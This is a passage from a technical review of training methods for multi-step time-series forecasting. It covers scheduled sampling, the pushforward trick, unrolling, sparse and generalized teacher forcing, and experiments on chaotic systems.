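We can't tell how much of single-pass models' success comes from avoiding feedback, because their developers changed other things too. Toto 2.0 also has new training data, a new optimizer and a new type of output. Two studies from 2026 varied block length more deliberately, both on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks.

Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, trained patch-by-patch models with patches of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 values. Overall accuracy was best at 64 and fell as patches got smaller or larger. The patch size that most often had the lowest absolute error was 16 on the 55 short-horizon tasks and 128 on the 42 tasks with medium and long horizons.

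Fewer rounds of feedback would explain why larger patches suit longer horizons, but the coarser input might also explain it, because the same patch size applied to the history and the forecast. Yehya and colleagues also trained single-pass models, which did best with the smallest patches in every comparison, at both short and long horizons. Coarse input therefore seems to be a disadvantage in itself, which the benefit of fewer rounds outweighs in patch-by-patch models at longer horizons. The evidence is indirect, because the two families of models also differ in normalization, output layer and number of weights.

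Wen and colleagues produced each forecast in a single pass and varied the length of the masked blocks in training. With isolated masked patches of 16 values, the error of the forecast distributions was 0.514 on the benchmark's scale. It fell to 0.482 with blocks of four patches and to 0.480 with blocks of eight. The training data overlapped with 23 of the 97 tasks, equally for all three versions. A network trained only on short gaps is evidently poor at long ones, even without feedback. This is also a mismatch between training and use, but it is not exposure bias, because no predictions enter the input.

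Neither study ran the same trained network with and without feedback. That comparison would show more clearly how much error the feedback itself adds.

### What a direct forecast gives up

Separate models for lead times of 1 to 24 hours can't forecast hour 25. A network with 24 hourly outputs can't either, unless someone retrains it or feeds its forecasts back in as input. Placeholders let the horizon vary, but only up to the lengths at which the network still works well. A one-step model can forecast any number of steps ahead by reusing its own output, though its distant forecasts may be poor.

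Direct models also need more parameters if the lead times share none. A linear one-step model that reads the last week of hourly data has 168 weights, and 96 such models have 16,128. Modern networks largely avoid this. Timestral uses copies of a single learned placeholder and the same output layer for every patch, so its size does not grow with the horizon. However, the separate placeholders roughly double the number of units to process in training.

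Even with shared weights, the forecasts for different steps may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a factory will start a large machine at either 2 or 3 o'clock tomorrow, with equal probability, and run it for one hour. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error assigns half the machine's load to each hour, a pattern that can't occur. A rollout that feeds back such averages has the same problem, so only rollouts that feed back one possible outcome at each step can avoid it.

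Ignoring the dependence between time steps matters most for forecasts of uncertainty. Many foundation models return quantiles, such as the load that the true value has a 90% chance of staying below, and Petralia and colleagues train theirs separately for each time step. These quantiles don't show whether errors in neighbouring hours are correlated. If the error in each of 24 hours has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, the error in the day's total has a standard deviation of 4.9 megawatt-hours when the hourly errors are independent and 24 megawatt-hours when they are perfectly correlated. A utility deciding how much energy to store needs to know which case applies, but the hourly quantiles are identical in both.

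A rollout can estimate the uncertainty in a daily total by drawing a random value from its forecast for the next hour, feeding that value back, and continuing to the end of the day. Each repetition gives one possible day, and the spread of the totals over many repetitions gives the uncertainty. This takes many runs of the network, and the simulated days are realistic only if the network forecasts well from its own sampled values.

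## Ways of feeding predictions back into training

One-step training never has a network forecast from its own predictions, but self-fed training does. Self-fed methods differ in where the generated inputs come from and how the training treats them.

A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a rollout, a weight affects a late prediction directly, by helping compute it, and indirectly, through the earlier predictions that are now inputs. Training can count both effects by passing gradients through the rollout. Alternatively, it can stop the gradient, which means treating the generated inputs as fixed numbers and counting only the direct effect.

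### Free running and scheduled sampling

Teacher forcing, free running and everything in between share one loop.

```
input = true value at step 0
for t = 1 to H:
    prediction = network(input)
    loss = loss + error(prediction, true value at step t)
    input = NEXT INPUT
adjust the weights to reduce the loss
```

With teacher forcing, NEXT INPUT is the true value at step t, and with free running it is the prediction. In scheduled sampling, the method of Bengio and colleagues, a coin flip chooses between them at every step. During training update $i$, the true value is chosen with probability $\varepsilon_i$, which starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules:

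$$\varepsilon_i = \max(\varepsilon, k - ci), \qquad \varepsilon_i = k^i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}.$$

The linear schedule lowers the share of true inputs at a steady rate $c$ to a floor of $\varepsilon$. The exponential schedule, with $k$ below 1, lowers it fastest at the start. The inverse sigmoid schedule keeps it high for a while and then drops. With $k = 1000$, the inverse sigmoid share is 98% after 3,000 updates, 48% after 7,000 and 4% after 10,000.

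The schedule starts slowly because an untrained network's predictions are close to random. Bengio and colleagues also trained a captioning network on its own words from the first update, and it scored 11.2, compared with 28.8 for teacher forcing. Flipping one coin for a whole sequence instead of one per word did about as badly, probably because consecutive errors built up while the network was still poor. But flipping a coin at each step makes long rollouts rare in training until late in the schedule, which is a drawback for long forecasts. At $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$, the chance that ten inputs in a row are all generated is 1 in 1,024.

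Teutsch and Mäder varied both choices. Their deterministic placement puts all the true inputs first. In a 24-step sequence with $\varepsilon_i = 0.25$, the network gets true inputs for the first six steps and its own predictions for the other eighteen. They also reversed the schedule, so that training starts using only the network's own predictions and the share of true inputs then rises, which they compare to a flipped classroom.

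Bengio and colleagues stopped the gradient at each sampled word. Their method was no slower than teacher forcing, since a recurrent network has to process the steps in order anyway. With teacher forcing, however, a Transformer can process all the steps of a sequence at once, because every input is known beforehand. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that ordinary scheduled sampling loses this advantage, because each generated input depends on the ones before it.

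### Data as Demonstrator

In Data as Demonstrator, Venkatraman and colleagues keep generation and fitting apart, so that the fitting is ordinary regression.

```
D = all pairs (true value at t, true value at t+1)
model = fit(D)
repeat N times:
    for each recorded series:
        run the model from the first true value to the end
        add each pair (prediction for t, true value at t+1) to D
    model = fit(D)
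return the model with the lowest error on validation series
```

The generated inputs are already fixed data when fitting begins, so no gradient passes through the rollout. The method doesn't need gradients and works with any regression technique. Because the true pairs stay in the dataset, the model is still trained on observed inputs too. However, every round requires a full refit on a growing dataset, which after ten rounds is almost eleven times its original size.

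### Gradients through every step

Full unrolling is free running with gradients backpropagated through the whole rollout. It minimizes the error of the model's own multi-step forecast, which is what a forecaster cares about, but this is difficult. Venkatraman and colleagues note that even for a linear model, where the one-step loss has a simple exact solution, the multi-step loss is not convex, so an optimizer can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

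The noisy series from the third explanation shows a further difficulty. Its model forecasts $c$ times the last measurement, and a five-step rollout multiplies by $c^5$. The error at step five is therefore

$$1 - 2(0.472)\,c^5 + c^{10},$$

with slope $10c^4(c^5 - 0.472)$. If training starts from $c = 0.2$, this slope is about 140 times smaller than that of the one-step loss. The search barely moves at first, which is one reason to begin with one-step training and unroll later.

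In a recurrent network, the difference between the gradients is easy to state. Let the hidden state be $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$ and the output $g(h_t)$. The gradient through many steps is built from a product with one factor per step:

$$\text{teacher forcing: } \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}, \qquad \text{full unrolling: } \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

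The extra gradient term follows the path from the hidden state through the output layer and back in as the next input. In *Learning from Predictions*, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos (2023) argue that such networks drift into unrealistic patterns largely because teacher forcing omits this term, so training doesn't constrain the output layer for repeated use. Like scheduled sampling, their method chooses randomly between true values and predictions as inputs, using more predictions as training proceeds, but it also passes the gradient back through those predictions.

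Unrolling takes a lot of memory because the computer has to keep the internal values of every step until it has computed the gradient. Cai and Lin used an unrolled version of their weather model for comparison. It had only two steps, but they still had to cut the number of examples processed at a time from 32 to 16.

### The pushforward trick

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, wanted most of the benefit of unrolling at a lower price. Their networks simulate fluid-like flows, and the loss for one example is

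$$\big\|f(x_t) - x_{t+1}\big\|^2 + \big\|f(\mathrm{sg}[f(x_{t-1})]) - x_{t+1}\big\|^2,$$

where sg marks a value whose gradient is stopped. The left-hand term is the ordinary one-step loss. For the other term, the network starts one step earlier, predicts $x_t$, and then has to reach the true $x_{t+1}$ from that prediction. This needs one additional run of the network per example but no memory for its internal values. (In mathematics, the pushforward of a distribution through a function is the distribution of the function's outputs, which is where the network's second input comes from.)

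Brandstetter and colleagues found that stopping the gradient was both faster and more stable. They were unsure why, but suspected that it keeps the errors in the generated input large enough to learn from. This is plausible because, if gradients pass through both steps, training can reduce the loss by making the first prediction an easier input for the second step, without making the second step better at handling realistic errors.

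Feeding a model's predictions back into training can fail if it starts too early. *BubbleML* (2023), a collection of boiling simulations with benchmark models, increased the probability of doing this at each update as training progressed, reaching 50% halfway through. Doing it on every update did not work.

### Replay buffers and frozen copies

A replay buffer gives the network inputs from much later in a rollout, still at the price of one step per update.

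```
fill the buffer with true states and their dates
repeat:
    take a state dated t from the buffer
    prediction = network(state)
    adjust the weights to reduce error(prediction, true state at t+1)
    put the prediction in the buffer, dated t+1
    now and then, replace a buffered state with a true one
```

A state that goes through this loop twenty times has had twenty steps of feedback, but each gradient covers only one step. *FuXi* (2023), which describes a 15-day weather model, says the technique imitates long rollouts with less computation and memory. The states do have to be stored, and Cai and Lin's buffer held 250 of them, or about a gigabyte for their regional maps. Some stored states also come from an older version of the network, whose mistakes may differ from those of the current version.

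Cai and Lin's own method, Self-Output Fine-Tuning, accepts that staleness completely. They train a network to predict one step, make a copy and freeze it. Only the frozen copy with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ generates inputs, and the network being trained has to reach the true state from them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta\big(\mathrm{sg}[f_{\theta_{\text{base}}}(X_{t-1})]\big) - X_{t+1} \big\|_1.$$

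The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute errors. The original training took 24 hours on eight H200 processors, and the fine-tuning took four to six more hours, about as long as each method it was compared with. Unlike in the pushforward trick, the generator never improves, and there is no one-step loss on true inputs, so fine-tuning no longer trains the network on the first step of a forecast.

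*Seq-Flow* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates predictions with a moving average of the network's recent weights, a compromise between a frozen generator and one that changes at every update. The model keeps a set of possible futures and revises them whenever an observation arrives, starting from its previous forecast instead of random noise. Past mistakes enter through that starting point, while the observed history stays correct. Training stops the gradient, limits the self-fed run to at most four revisions, and mixes some random noise into each reused forecast.

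### Added noise as the cheap substitute

The option that takes the least compute is to add random numbers to the true input and keep the true target, which requires no extra run of the network. This is done in the hope that the network learns to tolerate errors in general. Cai and Lin used normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 as another comparison. BubbleML added noise on the updates that did not use the pushforward trick, but describes the network's own errors as closer to those that build up in a rollout.

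For small noise with standard deviation $s$, the expected loss becomes roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_t) - x_{t+1})^2\big] + s^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x_t)^2\big].$$

The added term penalizes the model's slope, which is how much the model amplifies small errors in its input. This would have suited Venkatraman and colleagues' unstable slot-car model, but the penalty lowers every slope, including those already too low.

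In every row of the table below, the target is the true next value.

| Method | Generated or altered input | Gradients through the rollout | Main cost beyond one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | Random mix of true values and current predictions | Usually stopped | Steps must run in order |
| Data as Demonstrator | Saved rollouts, alongside all true inputs | No | A refit per round on a growing dataset |
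| Full unrolling | Current predictions at every later step | Yes | Time and memory grow with the number of steps |
| Pushforward trick | Current one-step prediction, alongside true inputs | Stopped | One more run of the network |
| Replay buffer | Stored predictions, often many steps old | Stopped | Storage for the states |
| Self-Output Fine-Tuning | One-step prediction of a frozen copy | Stopped | One more run and a second set of weights |
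| Added noise | True value plus random numbers | No rollout | Almost none |

### The noisy series again

In the noisy series, measurements have variance 1, and the covariance between measurements $h$ steps apart is $0.8 \times 0.9^h$. One-step training gives the multiplier 0.72. Now fine-tune on the predictions of a frozen copy. The input is $0.72\,y_{t-1}$, the target is $y_{t+1}$, and the best multiplier is again the covariance divided by the variance of the input:

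$$c = \frac{0.72 \times 0.648}{0.72^2} = \frac{0.648}{0.72} = 0.90.$$

This is the hidden quantity's own rate of decay and, as in the third explanation, the right multiplier for a prediction.

Full unrolling with a loss on step five alone fits $c$ so that $c^5$ equals the best five-step coefficient, 0.472, which gives $c = 0.472^{1/5} = 0.861$. With the pushforward trick, $c$ settles where the two parts of the gradient cancel, at $c^3 + 0.352c = 0.72$, or $c = 0.766$. Adding noise with standard deviation $s$ gives $c = 0.72/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.576 for $s = 0.5$.

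| Training | Multiplier | Error at 1 step | At 2 steps | At 5 steps | At 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.72 | 0.482 | 0.597 | 0.855 | 0.981 |
| Added noise, $s = 0.5$ | 0.576 | 0.502 | 0.680 | 0.944 | 0.998 |
| Pushforward trick | 0.766 | 0.484 | 0.584 | 0.820 | 0.966 |
| Full unrolling, step five only | 0.861 | 0.501 | 0.589 | 0.777 | 0.925 |
| Frozen copy's predictions | 0.90 | 0.514 | 0.606 | 0.791 | 0.927 |
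| 0.72 on observed, 0.90 on generated | both | 0.482 | 0.580 | 0.777 | 0.922 |

Fine-tuning on the frozen copy's predictions removes most of the excess error at step five but makes the first step 6.7% worse. Full unrolling removes all of the excess at step five and makes the first step 4.1% worse. The pushforward trick removes less of the excess, but it barely worsens the first step because its loss still contains the one-step term. Data as Demonstrator behaves similarly. With five-step recordings, its first round moves the multiplier from 0.72 to 0.78.

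Adding noise to the training inputs makes the forecasts worse at every lead time. Here the predictions are smoother than the measurements, so noisier inputs are the opposite of what the network receives in a rollout. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would have almost no effect, since it would only lower the multiplier from 0.720 to 0.718.

The last row of the table is the best possible at every lead time, because $0.72 \times 0.9^{h-1}$ equals $0.8 \times 0.9^h$, the best coefficient for $h$ steps. A tag marking each input as observed or generated, as in the third explanation, would let one network do this. So would keeping both networks after fine-tuning, with the original for the first step and the fine-tuned one for the rest. Cai and Lin use the fine-tuned network throughout. (When the input window holds several values, some windows mix observations with predictions, and two networks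 would no longer be enough.)

The two-step forecast was also worse after fine-tuning than after one-step training, even though fine-tuning trains on exactly two steps. During fine-tuning, the loss reached the best two-step value, 0.580, but the frozen copy was making the first step, multiplying by 0.72. In use, the new network makes that step and multiplies by 0.90 instead.

Refreshing the copy does not fix this. With a generator of 0.90, the best multiplier is $0.648/0.90 = 0.72$, so a second round of fine-tuning brings back the original model, and a third returns the multiplier to 0.90. If the model were updated in small steps and the generator followed gradually, the multiplier would instead settle at 0.805, the square root of the best two-step coefficient, 0.648. This is a good argument for the moving average that Huang and colleagues introduced to steady the training.

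Cai and Lin support their loss with a theorem for linear models, which bounds the error of a $k$-step rollout by twice the fine-tuning loss plus terms for the difference between the networks. The proof compares the $k$-step forecast with the true state two steps ahead, so for any $k$ above 2 it bounds the distance to the wrong target. For $k = 2$ the bound is valid but loose. In the noisy series it is 1.27, which is larger than the error of 1 from always forecasting the average.

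### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling can have the wrong optimum even with unlimited data and a network that can represent the truth. The argument needs only two symbols. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the network's, and let $\mathrm{KL}$ measure the mismatch between two distributions, with zero for a perfect match. If the coin keeps the true first symbol with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is, apart from a constant,

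$$\mathrm{KL}[P_1 \| Q_1] + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1} \mathrm{KL}[P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}] + (1-\varepsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1} \mathrm{KL}[P_2 \| Q_{2|z}].$$

In the last term, the network's input is a first symbol $z$ sampled from its own predictions, while the target is the second symbol of the real sequence. Because $z$ is independent of that sequence, the best prediction for every $z$ is $P_2$, the overall distribution of second symbols.

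Suppose that load is high or low with equal probability and stays the same in the next hour with probability 0.9. After a high first hour, the optimal network gives "high" a probability of $0.9\varepsilon + 0.5(1-\varepsilon)$. This is 0.9 with teacher forcing ($\varepsilon = 1$), 0.7 when half the inputs are generated ($\varepsilon = 0.5$), and 0.5 when all of them are ($\varepsilon = 0$). By the end of the schedule, the network should ignore its input and only track its position in the sequence. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling did well in captioning because training stopped before the network reached that point.

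The argument is much weaker for point forecasts. A predicted load is computed from the observed past rather than drawn at random, so it still helps predict what comes next. In the noisy series, training on predictions raised the multiplier instead of pushing it towards zero. Huszár says scheduled sampling is harder to analyse when it always feeds back the most likely symbol, though he expects the general point to hold.

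The objection holds in a milder form, because measurement noise makes 0.90 the wrong multiplier for an observed input. If the forecaster could measure the hidden quantity exactly, the best multiplier would be 0.9 for both observed and generated inputs, and training on the model's own predictions would not change the one-step optimum. For linear models, then, the objective is improper only if the inputs lack information. The full objection applies to networks that feed back random draws, as a forecaster would to simulate possible days. Stopping the schedule early reduces the problem but does not remove it.

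### True targets for a rollout that has gone elsewhere

Every method in the table uses the recorded next value as the target, even when the rollout has diverged from the recording. For example, suppose the true value in a logistic map series is 0.60 and the model predicts 0.62. The next recorded value is 0.888, but the map would take 0.62 to 0.872. Self-fed training therefore trains the network to output 0.888 when the input 0.62 is its own prediction, while one-step training trains it to output 0.872 when 0.62 is observed.

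With such a target, the network should move the system forward and remove the existing error in the same step, which means an amplification of zero in the error recursion. Brandstetter and colleagues present this as an advantage and relate the pushforward trick to zero-stability, a condition from numerical analysis that limits how strongly a solver passes on small disturbances. Whether it is an advantage depends on the kind of error. If the prediction has an artefact that real states never show, such as a faint grid pattern on a temperature map, the network can learn to remove it without affecting real inputs. But a storm predicted 50 kilometres too far east looks like any other storm, so the network has no information with which to correct it.

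The conflict gets worse with each step. In the logistic map, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.2 in about 15 steps, and by then the generated value is almost useless for predicting the recorded one. Loss terms for steps that far ahead therefore push the network towards flat forecasts, which reduce squared error, even if its weights could have represented the map exactly. This is a problem when forecasts need realistic peaks.

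The usual solution is to keep the rollout short. The pushforward trick and Self-Output Fine-Tuning use a single generated step, after which most predictions are still close to the recording. However, short rollouts don't directly train the network on the inputs it receives late in a ten-day forecast. They rely on the assumption that a network that can handle small errors will never accumulate large ones.

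### Exploding gradients in chaotic systems

Full unrolling makes gradients explode in chaotic systems, because the gradients contain the same products of Jacobians that amplify forecast errors. The Lyapunov exponent sets how fast they grow. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that, for common types of recurrent network, gradients stay bounded if the network settles into a fixed point or a cycle but diverge if its dynamics are chaotic. A network that has learned a chaotic system must itself be chaotic, so learning the system well makes the gradients diverge.

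For the logistic map, the typical factor is 1.42 per step, or about 1,200 after 20 steps and 47 million after 50. Special architectures do not help, because any design that rules out exploding gradients also rules out chaos. Clipping, which scales an oversized gradient down before each update, does not help either. It limits the size of the update, but the direction still comes almost entirely from the most distant and most amplified terms.

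Mikhaeil and colleagues' answer is sparse teacher forcing. The network runs freely for $\tau$ steps, and then the training replaces its hidden state with one computed from the measurement at that time. This puts the rollout back on the recorded path and cuts the chain of Jacobians. For the interval they recommend the time in which a small error doubles,

$$\tau = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The interval is about two steps for the logistic map and eleven for the ten-dimensional Hénon map. Shorter intervals keep the network from learning slow patterns, and longer ones let the gradients grow. The forecaster must estimate $\lambda$ from the data, and the method keeps the gradients moderate on average but does not strictly bound them.

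Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, correct the state a little at every step instead of completely at some steps. They took up an idea from 1992 and mix the network's state $z_t$ with the state $\bar{z}_t$ inferred from the data:

$$\tilde{z}_t = (1-\alpha)\,z_t + \alpha\,\bar{z}_t.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives teacher forcing, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives free running. Each step's Jacobian carries a factor of $1-\alpha$, so the product over $n$ steps is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^n$. If no Jacobian stretches an error by more than a factor of $\sigma_{\max}$, then $\alpha = 1 - 1/\sigma_{\max}$ guarantees that the product won't explode, however long the sequence.

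The guarantee covers the worst case and can be much too cautious. The slope of the logistic map reaches 3.7 at the ends of its interval, which gives $\alpha = 0.73$. But the typical factor is only 1.42, and multiplying it by 0.27 reduces it to 0.38 per step. A gradient from ten steps back would then shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, too small for the network to learn from. An $\alpha$ of 0.30 would balance the typical factor. Researchers often tune the value. *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025), which uses generalized teacher forcing as its comparison method, tried six settings from 0 to 0.5.

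Both kinds of forcing bring back some of the mismatch that free running was meant to remove. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes them as interventions that change the network's free dynamics during training. With $\alpha = 0.3$, forcing shrinks every error by 30% before the next step, which doesn't happen in a real forecast. Unlike most forecasters, the two groups judged their networks mainly on whether a long free run had the right overall shape and rhythms. Mikhaeil and colleagues consider step-by-step error less meaningful for chaotic series. A network can get the overall shape and rhythms right and still lose track of the actual trajectory as fast as any other.

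Methods that stop the gradient after one step avoid exploding gradients because they do not multiply Jacobians across steps. But they cannot adjust a weight based on its effect on the forecast ten steps later.

### Predictions as inputs and predictions as targets

Self-fed training uses the model's predictions as inputs but keeps recorded values as the targets, which distinguishes it from training on synthetic data, where a model's outputs serve as the targets. If the model of the noisy series were trained with its own forecasts as targets, the multiplier 0.72 would already have a loss of zero, so training would not change it and the 10% excess error at five steps would remain.

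With limited data, training on a model's own output can make the model worse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that generative models trained on the output of earlier models degrade over successive rounds, losing rare cases first. They called this model collapse. It occurs even in a simple statistical model that estimates an average from $n$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. If each new round draws $n$ values around the last estimate and discards the old ones, it adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of the estimate. The tenth estimate therefore has ten times the variance of the first, which was based on real data.

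Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on discarding the old data. If each round adds its output to a pool that still contains the real measurements, each new batch has less influence than the last. In the averaging example, round $i$ adds only $\sigma^2/(n i^2)$ to the variance, which is 1.55 times its original value after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65 times that value. The synthetic values still add no information about the real average, so the first round's estimate remains the best.

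Data as Demonstrator also accumulates model output over many rounds, but it pairs every generated input with a recorded value, so its targets are not built from earlier estimates. The method is limited by the recorded data because every round uses the same few thousand true values as targets. If the system has changed since they were recorded, training on more of the model's own predictions will not reveal the change.

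## Tests on time series and small dynamical systems

Small simulated systems are the easiest place to test whether training a model on its own predictions reduces how much error grows with the forecast horizon, because the experimenter controls the noise and keeps the system's rule the same in training and testing. Even in these systems, results conflict, with the switch from teacher forcing to free running lowering the error more than 20-fold in one experiment and raising it 8-fold in another.

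### Six chaotic systems over one Lyapunov time

Teutsch and Mäder trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on noise-free data from six chaotic systems. In both training and testing, each network read 150 true values and then forecast one Lyapunov time ahead. The table gives the average error for four of the systems as a percentage of the data's standard deviation. Scheduled sampling lowered the share of true inputs from one to zero during training, and the reverse schedule raised it from zero to one.

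| System | Steps forecast | Teacher forcing | Free running | Scheduled sampling | Reverse schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 182 | 34.5 | 3.42 | 5.08 | 0.93 |
| Rössler | 121 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Lorenz | 111 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Lorenz'96 | 12 | 3.81 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 1.68 |

Free running clearly beat teacher forcing on the Thomas and Rössler systems but did clearly worse on Lorenz and Lorenz'96. On Mackey–Glass, its error was 24 times lower than teacher forcing's. The comparison is unclear for the sixth system, a four-variable version of Rössler, because the paper lists two errors for teacher forcing, 0.44% and 0.76%, and free running's 0.60% lies between them. A version of the reverse schedule performed best on all six systems.

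These averages combine how large the error is with how fast it grows. Teutsch and Mäder also report the error over the last tenth of each forecast, which helps separate the two. On Lorenz, the free-running network's error in the last tenth was 9% above its average, compared with 48% for the teacher-forced network. The free-running network's error curve was flatter on all six systems. On Lorenz, free running reduced horizon drift but made the forecast worse throughout.

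Teutsch and Mäder noticed that free running did better on the less chaotic systems and teacher forcing on the more chaotic ones, but cautioned that six systems are too few to establish this. There are two more reasons to doubt this pattern. They ranked the systems by Lyapunov exponent per unit of time, but the networks predict step by step. Small errors grow by about 0.8% per step in their Rössler data and 0.9% in their Lorenz data, yet different methods did better on the two systems. The pattern also disappeared when they replaced the GRU with an LSTM. Teacher forcing then did better on Thomas, Rössler and Lorenz, and free running did better on Lorenz'96, so the better method changed on three of these four systems.

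### Why would it help to start with free running?

The usual argument for scheduled sampling is that an untrained network needs true inputs at first. Teutsch and Mäder suggest that starting with true inputs leads the network to a solution that only looks good, and that the network stays there when it later receives its own predictions as inputs. Training then ends too soon, because they stopped each run after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) without a 1% improvement.

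Some of the data fit this account. On Mackey–Glass, the teacher-forced network stopped training after 44 epochs and the free-running one after 4,713. On Rössler, training with pure teacher forcing lasted 500 epochs. The network trained on the reverse schedule had also reached pure teacher forcing by epoch 500, but it trained for another 4,000 epochs and ended with an error about 40 times lower.

The length of training can't be the whole explanation. After 427 epochs on Thomas, when free running stopped, the reverse schedule already had half its error. On Lorenz'96, the reverse schedule trained for slightly fewer epochs than teacher forcing and still had less than half the error. Nor does the reverse schedule's advantage over scheduled sampling come from more tuning, since both had ten attempts with different schedule lengths. (Teacher forcing and free running had no schedule to tune, so the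 comparison with them is less even.)

Optimizer settings clearly matter, though. With a simple recurrent network on Lorenz'96, the reverse schedule failed badly because an automatic rule cut the learning rate too early. Removing that rule lowered the validation loss from 0.373 to 0.012. Some of the large differences in the table may therefore be due to training runs that got stuck rather than to the choice of inputs.

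A schedule ending in pure teacher forcing gives the best rollouts. This is possible because, with noise-free data and enough history, the system's exact rule has zero loss under both kinds of training. The only difficulty is finding that rule, and the last phase can refine the solution without making the rollouts worse. With noisy measurements, the two objectives have different minima. In the noisy series of the earlier sections, a final phase of teacher forcing would bring the multiplier back to 0.72, the value that made long forecasts poor.

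Teutsch and Mäder ran only one test on measured data, a series of laser intensities, and it doesn't settle whether the recipe works with noise. The reverse schedule improved on free running by 6% over 20 steps and by 26% over 200. But the best schedules were so long that the share of true inputs had reached only about 1.5% and 2.4% when training ended, which means the networks trained almost entirely by free running.

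They also tried sparse teacher forcing, Mikhaeil and colleagues' method for chaotic data, which had a lower error than free running on four of the six systems. The method supplies a true value once per error-doubling time, which is 0.69 of a Lyapunov time. Each training sequence lasted one Lyapunov time, so it included only one true value. Evidently, even occasional correction of a rollout during training can help.

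### One LSTM trained both ways

*Robustness of LSTM neural networks for multi-step forecasting of chaotic time series* (Sangiorgio and Dercole, 2020) compared teacher forcing with free running on noise-free chaotic data and recommended free running. The free-running networks were more accurate, and their accuracy varied less across the states of the system. Sangiorgio and colleagues later used the same set-up for the noise experiments described under the first explanation. The LSTMs trained each way compare as follows on the ten-dimensional Hénon map.

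| Noise | Average $R^2$, teacher forcing | Average $R^2$, free running | Steps with $R^2$ above 0.5, teacher forcing | Steps with $R^2$ above 0.5, free running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99 | 108 |
| 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 63 | 72 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 54 | 63 |
| 5% | −0.19 | 0.32 | 36 | 36 |

The gap in average $R^2$ widens from 0.04 to 0.51 as the noise increases, but the useful range grows by nine steps at most, and doesn't grow at all with 5% noise. As in the comparison with the true equations, much of the improvement comes at lead times where neither forecast is much use. The other three maps show the same pattern.

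The ranges in the table are all multiples of nine because each value of this map depends only on the values nine and ten steps earlier. The first nine predictions use observed data, the next nine use those predictions, and so accuracy falls in blocks. Within each block, the teacher-forced LSTM's accuracy dropped when less accurate predictions first entered the input, then partly recovered even though the lead time was still increasing. Amplification by the system can't explain this pattern, and free running removed the dip. This is unusually direct evidence of exposure bias, in a network whose hidden state let it adjust after a few steps.

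Sangiorgio and colleagues also forecast hourly ozone in Chiavenna up to 48 hours ahead. Near the end of the 48 hours, $R^2$ was about 0.4 for the free-running LSTM and 0.2 for the teacher-forced one. But a simple feed-forward network that predicted all 48 hours at once also reached about 0.4, though it never received its own predictions in training or in use. Like the free-running LSTM, it was trained with a loss that covered real 48-hour forecasts, which may account for most of the gain over teacher forcing on this series.

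Training a network for accurate multi-step forecasts can make its long-run behavior less realistic. In *Neural Predictors' Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sangiorgio, Dercole and Guariso, 2021), networks trained to predict one step ahead reproduced the long-run statistics of chaotic systems. Networks trained over many steps forecast accurately for several Lyapunov times but were unsuitable for reproducing those statistics.

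### Two series without a gain and one flow with a large one

Vlachas and Koumoutsakos compared teacher forcing, scheduled sampling with stopped gradients, and their own version of scheduled sampling, which passes gradients back through the predictions. They published the final version as *Learning on predictions* (2024).

On Mackey–Glass, all three methods had about the same RMSE at both noise levels tested. On monthly air pressure at Darwin, Australia, neither self-fed method improved on teacher forcing. The third test was a simulated flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular cycle. The networks trained on 200 snapshots and forecast 1,000 steps, with four random seeds for each method. The paper's method greatly reduced the error for both kinds of network tested. For one kind, it was the only method whose forecast still looked like the simulated flow after 120 steps.

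The length of the forecasts probably explains much of the difference. The Mackey–Glass forecasts covered eight Lyapunov times, over which a small error grows about 3,000-fold, so the average includes many steps at which no training method could do well. A forecast of monthly pressure 100 months ahead has a similar problem. The cylinder flow repeats itself, so a good model can stay accurate indefinitely, and nearly all the error comes from imperfect learning.

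On the cylinder flow, the teacher-forced network's one-step training error kept falling while its rollout error on validation data rose. Scheduled sampling with stopped gradients also failed there, because the training error did not fall as the share of predictions among the inputs increased. This is the clearest case in these experiments where passing gradients through the rollout mattered.

### Scheduled sampling on three series

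Green and colleagues ran a more recent comparison alongside the fixed-input experiment described under the third explanation. They trained small one-step networks on Weather, ETTh1 and Mackey–Glass with random shocks, and used them to forecast 20 steps ahead. Scheduled sampling lowered the share of true inputs from 100% to 20% during training. For every method, including teacher forcing, they kept the version of the network with the lowest rollout error on validation data rather than the lowest one-step error.

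The table gives the rollout's MSE divided by that of the teacher-forced network, for the early and late parts of the forecast, with the spread over five random seeds. The tagged networks also received a marker showing which inputs were predictions.

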